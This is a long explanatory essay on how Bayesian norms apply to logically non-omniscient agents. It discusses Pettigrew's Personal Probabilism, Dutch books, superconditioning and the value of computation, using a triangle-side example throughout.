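We can write each world as a list of ones and zeros, with 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. In the triangle example, the lists for 984, 985 and 986 are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). De Finetti proved that prices are coherent over a set of worlds exactly when they are a weighted average of the lists for those worlds, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the convex hull of the lists.

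The prices 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 are in the hull, since we get them by giving the three worlds weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The prices 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 are outside it, because every weighted average of the three lists adds up to 1 and these prices add up to 1.1.

Geometry also shows which bets to offer. If we treat each list as a point in space, the hull is a flat triangle with the three worlds at its corners, and the prices 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 are a point outside it. We can always fit a plane between the hull and a point outside it. Here, one such plane is the set of points whose coordinates add up to 1.05. This sum gives equal weight to all three coordinates, so the bookie should sell equal numbers of bets on all three lengths. This is the book from before, in which the agent pays $1.10 for a certain dollar.

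This theorem needs only lists of ones and zeros, so it still applies when some of the worlds are impossible. Pettigrew uses it to state a norm he calls Personal Probabilism: your credences ought to be a weighted average of the worlds that are personally possible for you. The norm gives the ordinary laws of probability if those are exactly the logically possible worlds, and it can be weaker if they are not.

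The norm becomes stricter as the calculation proceeds. Suppose the agent notices that a right triangle with two legs of 697 would have a hypotenuse of about 985.7. Its own triangle has one slightly shorter leg, so the agent can rule out the world in which the hypotenuse is 986, even though it has not yet found the answer.

| Lengths still open | Prices allowed for 984, 985 and 986 | Are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 allowed? |
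|---|---|---|
| 984, 985 and 986 | Any three prices that are not negative and add up to 1 | Yes |
| 984 and 985 | 0 for 986, and two prices for the others that add up to 1 | No |
| 985 | 0, 1 and 0 | No |

Under this norm, a price-only book counts against the agent because the agent loses in every world it has left open. An answer-dependent book doesn't count against the agent until the agent has finished the computation. If the agent then keeps selling the bet on 985 for $0.40, it is irrational, and the buyer no longer needs to know anything the agent doesn't. The norm also applies to the triangle and the fixed horse race in the same way, since the agent had three worlds open in both cases.

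Pettigrew does not endorse the Dutch book argument. He discusses it because it is one of the two main reasons people give for requiring logical omniscience. The other is an argument about accuracy, which involves no betting. A set of credences is accuracy-dominated if some other set is more accurate in every world under consideration. In 2009 Joel Predd and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when the credences lie outside the convex hull. The proof covers the Brier score and a large family of similar measures, for which expected accuracy, calculated using a given credence, is highest for that credence alone.

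So the accuracy argument also depends on the choice of worlds. An agent with credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 cannot be sure of improving its Brier score while all three lengths are open. Moving to 0, 1 and 0 would improve its score from 0.54 to 0 if the side is 985, but worsen it from 0.74 to 2 if the side is 984 or 986. The move is guaranteed to improve the score only if the agent has already ruled out 984 and 986.

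### How each thing learned adds a rule

Even the addition law for credences is something an agent has to earn on this view. Pettigrew imagines someone with credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C happens to be "A or B". At first they have not looked at how the sentences are built, so they don't know that C has anything to do with the other two. Any combination of true and false is personally possible, which makes eight worlds:

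| World | A | B | C, which is "A or B" | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Learning that A and B cannot both be true |
| 2 | True | True | False | Learning that C is "A or B" |
| 3 | True | False | True | Neither |
| 4 | True | False | False | Learning that C is "A or B" |
| 5 | False | True | True | Neither |
| 6 | False | True | False | Learning that C is "A or B" |
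| 7 | False | False | True | Learning that C is "A or B" |
| 8 | False | False | False | Neither |

While all eight worlds are open, every set of credences between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of them, so the person may have any credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Once they learn that C is "A or B", only worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 remain. Their credence in C must then be at least as high as each of their credences in A and B, and no higher than the sum of the two. If they later learn that A and B cannot both be true, world 1 is also ruled out, and their credence in C must equal the sum.

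The earlier example of credences 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B" shows how the verdict can change. These credences are acceptable while all eight worlds are open. They are still acceptable when four worlds are left, because the credence in "A or B" can then be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. A Dutch book becomes possible only when the person learns that A and B exclude each other, since the credence in "A or B" should then be 0.6.

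### Changing prices when a computation ends

The norm restricts which credences an agent may have before and after a discovery, but not how it gets from one set to the other. If the agent already had a credence in what it learns, Pettigrew recommends the standard rule, conditioning. The agent drops the worlds it has ruled out and scales up its credences in the rest until they add up to 1. Suppose an agent has credences of 0.3 in 984, 0.4 in 985 and 0.3 in 986, and then rules out 986. The remaining credences add up to 0.7, and dividing each by 0.7 gives about 0.43 for 984 and 0.57 for 985.

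David Lewis showed that an agent who plans to update in any other way faces a Dutch book spread over time. Suppose a calculator is about to show the agent only whether 986 is right. If 986 is wrong, the agent plans to price the bet on 985 at $0.50 instead of $0.57. A bookie can now sell the agent the bet on 985 for $0.40 and buy from it a bet that pays $0.50 if 986 is wrong. The second bet costs the bookie $0.35, because the agent's credence that 986 is wrong is 0.7.

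If 986 is right, the agent has paid $0.40 for a worthless bet and received $0.35, so it has lost $0.05. If 986 is wrong, the agent owes $0.50, but the bookie buys back the bet on 985 for the $0.50 that the agent now asks. The agent has again lost $0.05, whether the side is 984 or 985. The bookie needs to know only the agent's prices and its plan. The triangle example therefore shows that logical learning can go wrong in a way the agent could detect in advance, even if it has no idea what the calculator will report.

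Conditioning isn't enough, though, because agents sometimes learn things they had no credence in. The person with credences in A, B and C had no credence in the claim "C is 'A or B'", but learned it by looking at how the sentence was built. They also had no credences in the eight individual worlds, so they had nothing to scale up. For such cases Pettigrew uses a rule called superconditioning. The agent's credences must already be a weighted average of the open worlds. The agent picks weights that produce its current credences, discards those on the worlds it has ruled out, and scales up the rest. In effect, it conditions using credences in worlds it may never have considered.

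In Pettigrew's example, someone knows that C is "A or B" and has credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in C. They are about to complete a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. Weights of 2/12, 1/12, 6/12 and 3/12 on worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8 produce these credences. For example, A is true in worlds 1 and 3, whose weights add up to 3/12, or 1/4. If the truth table shows that A and B are both true, only world 1 remains, and all three credences rise to 1. Otherwise, the person discards world 1's weight of 2/12 and divides the other weights by 10/12. Their credences become 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B", which now obey the addition law.

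Pettigrew proves that any plan that breaks this rule lets a bookie profit, over time, in every personally possible world. He also shows that some other pair of starting credences and plan would be more accurate in every such world.

However, superconditioning doesn't always determine how much a discovery should change an agent's credences. Suppose the person with credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in C still has all eight worlds open and is about to learn whether C is "A or B". If all the weight is on worlds 1, 3, 5 and 8, learning that C is "A or B" changes none of the credences. If the weights treat A, B and C as independent, the credence in C rises to 0.52. Superconditioning permits both sets of weights and protects the person from a guaranteed loss with either.

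### Does the norm require anything?

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Dogramaci (2018) rejects restating the laws of probability in terms of ways the agent thinks the world might be. He worries that the resulting requirement is empty, because any claim "might be false for you or me or whoever". If someone doubts an obvious truth, a defender of the view can always say that the doubter had not ruled out the worlds in which it is false.

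Pettigrew replies that although there is no single claim of which everyone must be certain, it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. He has taught logic many times and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p". He has ruled out every world in which this fails, so he must be certain of it, even though a beginner need not be.

He adds that an agent can break the rule, because ruling out a world and setting a credence are separate processes. Completing a proof usually makes a person certain of the conclusion, but they can finish it and still have a credence of 0.5. The agent with the triangle might work out that the side is 985 and still quote $0.40 from an old price list.

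This answers the charge of emptiness, but what the norm requires now depends on when a person has ruled out a world. Pettigrew deliberately says little about this, since theories of updating usually assume that the agent has learned something and cover only what it should do next. Suppose the agent that was asked to add 1 to 298 a total of 587 times accepts every step but has never put the steps together. If it has ruled out the worlds in which 298 + 587 is not 885, the norm requires it to be certain of 885, and we are close to omniscience again. If it hasn't, it must have left open a world in which at least one step fails, although it would reject that failure as soon as someone pointed it out. Hacking would take the second option. According to Eells, in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Hacking allowed that a man can know p, know that p implies q and know how to draw the inference, "and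 yet not know q", because he has never put them together.

### Omniscience one level up

Another worry is that the norm replaces one kind of omniscience with another. It requires certainty about everything that is true in all the personally possible worlds, but someone might fail to notice that a claim is true in all of them, just as they might fail to notice that a formula is a tautology. Pettigrew disagrees. A claim is true in every personally possible world only if the person has ruled out every world in which it is false, and he says this cannot happen without their realising it.

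The reply is plausible for single claims, but the norm also restricts credences well below certainty. Elga and Rayo cite Dogramaci's example of a poker player about to be dealt a card from a shuffled deck. The player has credence 4/52 that it is an ace, 13/52 that it is a heart, and 1/52 that it is the ace of hearts. Anyone who understands the word "or" has ruled out all the worlds in which "the card is an ace or a heart" is false though one of its parts is true, or true though both are false. The norm therefore requires the player's credence in that sentence to be exactly 16/52. Yet we would often excuse a player for getting it slightly wrong in the middle of a game.

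A player who says 15/52 for "an ace or a heart" has added and subtracted credences incorrectly, rather than failed to notice that they ruled something out. A bookie could exploit the mistake. The player would buy bets on an ace and on a heart for a total of $17/52, and sell bets on "an ace or a heart" and on the ace of hearts for a total of $16/52. The payouts always cancel, so the player loses $1/52, or about two cents. This is a price-only book, so Personal Probabilism counts it against the player.

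With more claims, the arithmetic can become too much for anyone. Forty claims have over a trillion possible combinations of true and false, and checking whether forty prices are a weighted average of the combinations still open may be harder than the computation the agent was excused from doing. So the norm doesn't require the agent to work out the third side, but it still assumes that the agent can see everything that follows from its own prices.

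### Who sets the standard?

Hacking could have avoided this difficulty by excusing mistakes of that kind too, but Eells argues that he excused too much. In an ordinary Dutch book argument, the bookie doesn't know more than the agent about matters of fact but can be better at logic and mathematics. Hacking treated both kinds of knowledge alike, so his bookie may not know more than the agent about either. Eells concludes that if the agent doesn't know of an incoherence in its credences, the bookie can't know of it either and so cannot offer the bets. The agent would then be rational as long as it did not know that it was incoherent. For example, an agent that asked for prices of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 would escape criticism if it had not added them up.

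Pettigrew's version doesn't have this consequence, because it puts no condition on what the bookie knows. The three bets lose $0.10 in every world that the agent has left open, so the prices break the norm whether or not anyone has added them up. But this is also why his version requires the poker player to get 16/52. If a view of this kind requires that the agent be able to see the incoherence, ignoring your own prices becomes a defence. Leaving that requirement out, as Pettigrew does, makes some agents irrational because of sums they couldn't do. His choice seems better for the triangle, where there are only three prices to add, but it is less convincing when there are forty.

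Eells also complains that Hacking lets the agent set the standard, since the fewer logical facts an agent recognises, the fewer it has to respect. He suggests drawing the line by complexity instead, so that a rational agent must recognise simple logical facts but may miss complicated ones. Alternatively, rationality might come in degrees that depend on where each agent's line falls. He doesn't develop a measure of complexity, and the result about chains of obvious steps shows why it would be hard to require the simple facts without the complicated ones.

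Pettigrew thinks the standard should vary from person to person. A logic teacher who doubts a law they have proved a hundred times is in a different position from a student who has just encountered it. He treats the complaint that this excuses laziness as a separate issue about when an agent ought to reason more.

### Worlds that could not exist

Pettigrew doesn't need to say what a world is like in which a right triangle with legs of 696 and 697 has a third side of 984, though some readers will object that no such world exists. He requires only that each person has a set of worlds at any given time, and that every claim they have a credence in is either true or false in each of those worlds. Philosophers have proposed several ways to supply such worlds, the simplest of which treats a world as a set of sentences. The set can include "the third side is 984" along with the lengths of the legs.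 The betting argument needs only a world's list of truth values, such as (1, 0, 0).

A defender of the strict view can accept that the list exists and still ask why a gain of $0.40 in an impossible case should make up for a loss in the only possible one. Pettigrew answers that the agent has to choose before it can tell which case is impossible. This answer depends on his claim that we should judge rationality from the agent's perspective, so the impossible worlds add no further argument for his view, and someone who rejects that claim will not accept them either.

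Elga and Rayo try to use only possible worlds. They point out that words could have had different meanings. In some possible worlds, "and" doesn't work as it does in English, so the sentence "it is sunny and windy" can be true while "it is sunny" is false. A person can be unsure whether a sentence is true because they have not ruled out all of these worlds.

An obvious objection is that this approach makes mathematical mistakes look like mistakes about language. The logician Gottlob Frege built a system of mathematics on the assumption that every concept has an extension, roughly the collection of things it applies to. Bertrand Russell then showed him in a letter that the system led to a contradiction. Frege was wrong about extensions, not just about the word "extension". Elga and Rayo agree that he was, but reply that what someone believes depends on their whole pattern of credences in different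 situations, so we can't determine it just from the worlds they take seriously at one moment.

### Other ways to allow for ignorance of logic

Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) gives the agent credences about logic to explain how evidence that is already known can support a new theory. For example, astronomers knew about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein explained it with his theory of gravitation. Since they were already certain of the anomaly, learning about it could not make them more confident of the theory. Garber argued that they became more confident when they discovered that the theory entails the anomaly. This requires them to have had a credence below 1 in a logical fact.

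Garber starts with a simple language and adds a new sentence, "A entails B", for every pair of sentences in it. The agent may give these new sentences any credence, as long as its credence that A is true and entails B equals its credence that A and B are both true and A entails B. This rule ties the new sentences to their meaning, because an agent who is certain of A and of "A entails B" must then be certain of B. In the triangle case, the agent could begin with a credence of 0.4 that the legs' lengths entail a third side of 985. When it finishes the calculation, that credence rises to 1, and because the agent is certain of the legs' lengths, its credence that the third side is 985 also rises to 1.

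Pettigrew agrees that such credences are sometimes necessary. Suppose a scientist is already certain of the anomaly and has credences only in the theory and the anomaly. The world in which the theory is true and there is no anomaly then has a credence of 0, so discovering the entailment can't change the scientist's credences by ruling out that world. If the scientist also has a separate credence in the entailment, the discovery can change their credence in the theory. For example, suppose their credence is 0.3 that the theory is true and entails the anomaly, 0.2 that it is true and doesn't entail it, 0.1 that it is false and entails it, and 0.4 that it is false and doesn't entail it. Learning of the entailment raises their credence in the theory from 0.5 to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

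Eells objects that Garber asks both too much and too little of an agent. The agent must be certain of every tautology in the simple language, including those too long for anyone to check. But if that language covers only "and", "or", "not" and "if", the agent may doubt a triviality such as "everything that is red is red", because the sentence has no inner structure in that language. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson goes further and argues that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem of old evidence, and that a standard Bayesian solution exists. If he is right, the Mercury case is no longer a reason for having credences about entailment, though the triangle example still is.

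In 2004 Haim Gaifman proposed another way to restrict the language. His agent reasons within a limited language at any one time and has to be coherent only there. For the agent with the triangle, this language might contain the three claims about length but not the arithmetic that connects them with the legs. Pettigrew thinks his own account is more general, because it doesn't assume that reasoning always takes place within such a language, or that people learn logical facts only by following the rules of a formal system.

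Elga and Rayo's account, which gives one agent several sets of credences, is less strict than Pettigrew's about what an agent may do with information it already has. In a given situation, the agent has to respect only the obvious connections between the sentences it is paying attention to. The agent thinks by turning its attention from one part of a problem to another and conditioning on what each part reveals.

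In one example, someone offers Watson a £5 bet that pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence has three parts, joined by "and": "(it is sunny and not windy) or it is sunny", "it is not both windy and sunny", and "(it is sunny and windy) or it is windy". At first Watson considers the sentence as a whole and thinks it might well be true. Then he works through the parts and sees that the first is true exactly when it is sunny, the last is true exactly when it is windy, and the middle one rules out its being both. Each step removes some possibilities, and by the end his credence in the sentence is 0, so he declines the bet.

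Pettigrew could describe these steps in much the same way. The two accounts differ over information that an agent has but doesn't use. Imagine an agent that has memorized a list of right triangles, including one with sides of 696, 697 and 985. It can recite the list but doesn't think of it when a bookie asks for prices, and quotes $0.30, $0.40 and $0.30. Under Personal Probabilism, either the agent has ruled out 984 and 986, which makes its prices irrational, or it hasn't, although it could recite the answer on request. Elga and Rayo can say that the information was available to the agent for reciting the list but not for setting its prices.

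## When failing to compute is itself a mistake

Personal Probabilism lets the agent keep all three lengths open until it has ruled some of them out, but it doesn't require any particular effort to do so. Someone who never does any arithmetic will leave nearly everything open, and almost any prices they quote will satisfy the norm. Under the strict view, this person at least has a reason to think more, since each truth they learn brings them closer to the ideal. Pettigrew considers the objection that his account permits "logical sloth" and answers that laziness can be a mistake even when the resulting credences are acceptable. An agent may be right to have a credence of 0.4 in 985, given what it has ruled out, but wrong to have stopped working on the problem.

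### Savage's doubt about the cost of thinking

Savage raised the problem of the remote digit of π in 1967, in a passage that Seidenfeld and colleagues quote. He thought some departures from the theory of probability were inevitable and "some even laudable", such as declining to compute a digit when the work would cost more than the prize. He then asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would "entail paradox", as he was inclined to believe but could not prove.

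Strictly, the theory ranks acts by expected value and leaves open how a person arrives at the best one, which makes its demand odder than a wasteful computation. *Bounded Rationality*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, gives the example of an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The factors are 181 and 457. Anyone can say those two numbers, and it follows from arithmetic that they are the right ones. Under the theory, a person who wants the money should therefore say them, but isn't required to calculate them first.

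An agent that fits the theory perfectly should avoid calculating. Suppose it can turn left, turn right, or work out which is better and then turn. Calculating can only lead to a left or a right turn, and the agent could have made the better turn at once, without the effort of calculating. *Bounded Rationality* draws a similar lesson from chess. Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side has a winning strategy or both can force a draw, so if two perfect players cared only about winning, one would resign or they would agree to a draw before the first move. Human players think because they don't know what the analysis will show, and we can put a value on thinking only for an agent that is unsure of the result.

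### What an answer is worth in advance

The method comes from another 1967 paper, in which Good proved that a coherent agent never expects to do worse by collecting free evidence before it decides. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a neglected paper that Hosiasson published in 1931.

Suppose an agent has to choose between several options on Wednesday and can receive some information on Tuesday. It will update by conditioning and then choose whatever has the highest expected value. Let V be the highest expected value it can get without the information, and let V(E) be the highest it can get after learning a particular result E. As seen on Monday, the information is worth

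gain = [the sum, over all possible results E, of P(E) × V(E)] − V.

The expected gain from the information can't be negative. After any result, the agent can still choose what it would have chosen without the information, so it will switch only if another option now looks better. The expected gain is positive if the agent gives positive credence to some result that would make it switch.

Good was writing about evidence, but his proof works equally well for the result of a calculation, as long as the agent has left more than one result open. Pettigrew credits Hacking with seeing that Good's theorem can be used to answer the charge of laziness. Because calculating takes time and effort, Pettigrew weighs these against the expected gain to the agent's later choices. If the gain is greater, the agent ought to do the calculation, and we can criticise it if it doesn't.

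Suppose someone offers the agent a bet that pays $10 if the third side of the triangle is 985, at a price of $4.50. With a credence of 0.4, the agent values the bet at $4.00, so it declines and gets nothing. If it does the calculation first, it has a 0.4 chance, by its own estimate, of finding that the side is 985, and it would then buy the bet and make $5.50. Otherwise it would decline. Its expected profit is 0.4 × $5.50 = $2.20, so it should calculate if that costs less than $2.20.

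The gain depends on the price of the bet:

| Price of the $10 bet on 985 | Expected profit without calculating | Expected profit after calculating | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $3.00 (buys) | $3.60 | $0.60 |
| $3.50 | $0.50 (buys) | $2.60 | $2.10 |
| $4.00 | $0 (indifferent) | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| $4.50 | $0 (declines) | $2.20 | $2.20 |
| $9.00 | $0 (declines) | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Calculating is worth most when the agent would otherwise be undecided. At $1.00 the bet looks so good that the answer probably won't change the decision, and at $9.00 the agent would make little profit even if the side is 985.

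In the sale that started the discussion, the agent sold a $1 bet on 985 for $0.40 and lost $0.60. Suppose the buyer set the price and the agent could only accept or refuse. By the agent's own credences, selling at once had an expected value of zero. If it had calculated first, it would have sold only if the side was not 985, for an expected profit of 0.6 × $0.40 = $0.24. So the agent made a mistake if it could have done the calculation for less than 24 cents' worth of effort. If the legs had forty digits and the agent had ten seconds to answer, it couldn't have, and the sale was reasonable even though it was certain to lose money. The size of the loss doesn't affect whether the agent made a mistake. Skipping a calculation that took ten cents' worth of effort would have been just as much a mistake if the side had turned out to be 984 and the agent had made $0.40.

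In a version of Savage's example, someone has a credence of 1/10 that a remote digit of π is 7, and is offered a bet that costs $1.50 and pays $10 if it is. Computing the digit before deciding has an expected gain of 0.1 × $8.50 = $0.85. If the computation takes a day, they should decline the bet and do something else, as Savage wanted.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that proposals like Hacking's and Garber's lack a decision theory showing how a reasoner with limited powers would use its modified credences. Pettigrew's rule also partly answers this objection, since it covers at least the decision whether to think, using ordinary expected value.

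The rule also doesn't need a line between obvious truths, which everyone must accept, and obscure ones, which a rational person may doubt, because the excuse for being unsure depends on how much effort the reasoning takes. Anyone who understands "or" and "not" can see with almost no effort that "neither A nor B" implies "not A", so there is hardly ever an excuse for being unsure of it. A proof that takes an experienced logician one minute may take a student an hour, so the student has a better excuse. Eells wanted to draw the line by complexity but had no measure of it, and the rule uses effort instead.

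### Thinking when nothing is at stake

Most of what people could work out does not affect any bet. For these cases, Pettigrew uses a second version of Good's theorem, which replaces profit with accuracy. An agent that updates by conditioning never expects information to make its credences less accurate, and it expects an improvement if some result it considers possible would change its credences.

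With credences of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, the agent's Brier score will be 0.54 if the side is 985 and 0.74 otherwise. The expected score is 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.6 × 0.74 = 0.66, and finishing the calculation would reduce it to 0. To decide whether that is worth the effort, we need an exchange rate between accuracy and money. An agent that would pay $1 to lower its score by one point should spend up to $0.66 on the calculation, even if nobody offers it a bet.

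Pettigrew leaves the exchange rate open. If the agent can set it, an agent that cares nothing for accuracy can ignore any mathematics that doesn't affect its practical decisions. Many people will want to say that this agent is missing something, but that criticism doesn't follow from the rule.

The same reasoning gives Pettigrew an argument for the Asymmetry Thesis, the claim that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the world. If reasoning took no time or resources, an agent should learn every logical truth, since each one would improve its accuracy. Observations would still require time or resources, so the agent could rationally remain ignorant of facts about the world.

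But this makes the asymmetry depend on how much effort computation and observation happen to take. If observation also took no effort, the agent would have to be omniscient about horse races. And the bettor who lost on the fixed race would have been at fault if an effortless phone call could have revealed the fix. That seems right as a criticism of how the bettor prepared, but Smithies defends a different thesis, that ignorance of logic is a failing in itself.

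### A shortcut the agent has missed

The rule depends on the agent's estimate of what the calculation costs, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the agent plans to square both legs on paper and add the results, and estimates the cost at $3.00. That is more than $2.20, so it declines the $10 bet without calculating. But it only needed to check the last digits, because the sum of the squares ends in 5 and 985 is the only candidate whose square does too. That check takes a few seconds and costs perhaps a cent.

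For this bet, the shortcut is as good as the full calculation. The squares of 984 and 986 both end in 6, so the last digit always shows whether the side is 985. The shortcut would be less useful for a $10 bet on 984 at the same price of $4.50. The full calculation would then be worth 0.3 × $5.50 = $1.65. With probability 0.6, the last digit alone would leave the agent undecided between 984 and 986. The bet would then be worth $5.00 and cost $4.50, so knowing the last digit is worth only 0.6 × $0.50 = $0.30.

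Checking parity is quicker still. One leg is even and the other is odd, so the sum of their squares is odd, and 985 is the only odd candidate. Anyone who was satisfied with checking the last digits has overlooked a quicker method, just as the agent did.

Pettigrew's formula compares the gain from learning with its cost, which could mean the true cost or the agent's estimate of it. Whether the agent was at fault for declining the bet depends on which we use. If we use the true cost of the least costly method, the agent was at fault for missing something it had no way of seeing. This would bring back much of the strict view, because many hard problems have short solutions that nobody has found. Using the agent's estimate fits better with Pettigrew's principle that we should judge a choice from the perspective of the person making it. We would then excuse the agent, but it seems we would also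 have to excuse someone who never looks for shortcuts.

That second reading is less lenient than it appears, because an agent can also choose to look for a shortcut. Suppose the agent thinks there is a one-in-four chance that a minute's thought will turn up a method that takes almost no effort, and it values the minute at $0.25. Looking then has an expected gain of 0.25 × $2.20 = $0.55, which is more than the minute is worth, so the agent is at fault by its own estimates if it doesn't look. It seems fair to blame someone who has solved many puzzles about whole-number triangles and so expects a trick of this kind, but not a beginner, who may have no reason to expect one. The approach is less helpful when the agent has never considered whether a shortcut exists and so has no credence in it.

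### When the gain has no single value

Good's formula requires a credence for every possible result and credences about the bet given each result. Real agents often lack some of these. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.4 that the side is 985 and a credence of 0.5 that the sum of the squares ends in 5, but hasn't noticed that the claims are connected. It can check the last digit for $0.10 before deciding on the $10 bet at $4.50. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on the agent's credence that both claims are true, which it has never formed.

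Pettigrew handles this with the weights he uses for superconditioning. Each assignment of weights that fits the agent's credences gives its own value for the gain. Here are three of them:

| Weight on both claims being true | Credence in 985 if the sum ends in 5 | Credence in 985 if it doesn't | Expected gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | $1.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | $0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | $0 |

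With the weights in the last row, the two claims are independent, so the check can't affect the agent's decision about the bet. Pettigrew says the agent is obliged to do the reasoning only if the gain exceeds the cost on every permitted assignment. By this test, the agent needn't spend even one cent on the check.

The cautious test excuses people who fail to notice connections like this one, which is awkward because the charge of laziness was aimed at them. Pettigrew can still criticise someone who sees the link and doesn't bother to follow it up. A stricter test would require an agent to investigate whenever some assignment of weights favoured investigating. The agent would then have to check even the last digit of its phone number, if it had not yet ruled out a connection between that digit and the triangle, and such checks would leave no time for anything else.

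### Deciding how long to decide

The agent had to multiply 0.4 by $5.50 to find that the calculation was worth $2.20. That multiplication also took some effort, so perhaps the agent should first have asked whether it was worth doing, and whether asking was worthwhile, and so on. MacFie (2017) runs into this problem in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* when weighing the quality of uncertain judgments about mathematics against the computation they require. Allowing for uncertainty about one's own analysis "creates a regress", which MacFie avoids by assuming that whoever builds the model can always carry out the analysis, while conceding that this is not true. MacFie mainly looks for the best method an agent can use within a fixed computation budget, which doesn't determine how large that budget should be.

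Valuing each step of the calculation separately doesn't help either. If the agent learns only that 696² = 484,416, its credences about the third side need not change, and then the step is worth nothing by Good's formula. The same may be true of squaring 697. An agent that demanded a profit from each step would never start, even though the steps together are worth $2.20. The agent has to compare whole plans of calculation, which makes deciding what to calculate even harder.

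One way out is to say that the agent doesn't have to calculate the value of calculating. It only has to think for about the right length of time, and a habit can achieve that. *Bounded Rationality* cites the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's observation that people can catch a ball without computing its path if they move so that their angle to the ball stays within a certain range. The notes also describe artificial systems with a separate process that sets how precisely to compute, devoting more effort when more is at stake. Similarly, a person could make a habit of checking last digits before any long multiplication, without working out each time what the check will gain.

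People can acquire habits that give them roughly the right amount of thinking, but nobody has a habit that produces the third side of a triangle with forty-digit sides. This difference answers an objection that a defender of the strict view may raise: if the agent is allowed to think for the right length of time without working out what that is, we should also expect it to say "985" without working out the answer. A rough habit is also good enough in close cases. If the gain is $2.20 and the cost is $2.10, the wrong decision wastes only ten cents.

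A rough upper limit on what a calculation could gain is often enough to stop the regress. A calculation that costs more than the prize isn't worth doing, so Savage's bettor can decide not to compute the digit of π without estimating any probabilities. In the example from Seidenfeld and colleagues, the statistician knows that a random point in the circle has a probability of 2/π of landing in the square. If she knows only that π begins 3.14159, she can't tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a $1 bet on that outcome. But those digits place 2/π between 0.636618 and 0.636621, so she can stop calculating, because the wrong decision would cost her at most about two millionths of a dollar.

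The regress needn't stop anyone from acting, but it gives some support to Savage's suspicion of a paradox. If a theory required an agent to work out the best amount of thinking at every level, the agent would never finish. Appealing to habits and rough limits avoids this, but the theory then no longer specifies exactly how much an agent must think.

### What can a limited agent infer?

Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, agree with Hacking that we shouldn't require agents to be logically omniscient, but complain that his theory leaves them with no logical ability. They imagine an employee who wants to ask for a pay rise and knows that the boss is generous only on days when she cycles to work. Her bicycle isn't in the rack, so the employee puts off the request. People make inferences like this all the time, and Skipper and Bjerring want a theory of limited reasoners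 to specify which of them such reasoners can make.

Hacking had expected this kind of complaint. He wrote that the classical theory uses the Dutch book argument "to club a man into reasoning" and suggested there might be "a better club to hand". Skipper and Bjerring take the better club to be a bookie who knows no more than the agent, and reject it for the reason Eells gave, that such a bookie would miss whatever the agent missed. The comparison of gains and costs is more promising because it doesn't involve a bookie, but it can't show what the agent is able to work out.

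In their own model, Skipper and Bjerring give each agent a set of inference rules and a limit *n* on how many times it can apply them. One claim *n*-entails another if the agent can get from the first to the second in at most *n* steps. An agent with *n* at zero can't reason at all, and as *n* grows without bound, the agent approaches omniscience if its rules are complete.

This kind of entailment isn't transitive. An agent that starts from 298 + 1 = 299 and can add 1 to both sides only 500 times will reach 298 + 501 = 799 but not 298 + 587 = 885, although every equation in the series is one easy step from the one before. The model can therefore treat each step as easy without requiring the agent to know the total.

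After *n* steps of reasoning, the agent's credence in a claim can be as high as the combined probability of the open worlds from which the claim follows in *n* steps. Suppose that worlds with a total probability of 0.4 already include the claim that the third side is 985, and that the rest include only the lengths of the legs and the rules of arithmetic. If deriving 985 from the legs takes five steps, an agent that can take five steps can raise its credence from 0.4 to 1, while an agent that can take only four must stay at 0.4.

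Pettigrew replies that the two projects complement each other. Skipper and Bjerring can explain how an agent comes to learn a logical truth, while he explains when it should make the effort and how to update afterwards. This seems right, but it means that his rule is incomplete without a model like theirs, since the effort a calculation takes depends on which inferences the agent can make and how easily.

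Counting steps only roughly measures how hard a calculation is. If squaring any number is a single step, squaring 696 counts as no harder than squaring 6. Skipper and Bjerring deliberately leave the choice of rules open, so we could count single-digit multiplications instead. Squaring both legs in full then takes eighteen multiplications, while finding the last digits of the two squares takes two. An agent that can manage ten can't finish the full calculation, but it can settle the bet with the last digits. The model correctly counts 985 as an answer the agent can reach, because a short enough calculation leads to it. But an agent that hasn't noticed that calculation may use nine of its ten multiplications to square 696 and still have to guess.

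## Counting only the bets that a limited bookie could find

The agent that spends nine of its ten multiplications on squaring 696 will still lose to anyone who knows that the third side is 985. Following Eells, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that a bookie needs only one logical fact that the agent lacks. Making allowances for the agent doesn't change this, so another approach is to limit the bookie. The agent is then at fault only if it is open to a Dutch book that someone could find with a reasonable amount of computation. One side of the informal exchange about the triangle leaned towards this position. Unlike Hacking's bookie, the limited bookie may know more mathematics than the agent, but only what it can work out quickly.

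### Why nobody can avoid every book

The agent can check three prices by adding them up, but forty claims have over a trillion combinations of true and false. With 300 claims, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe.

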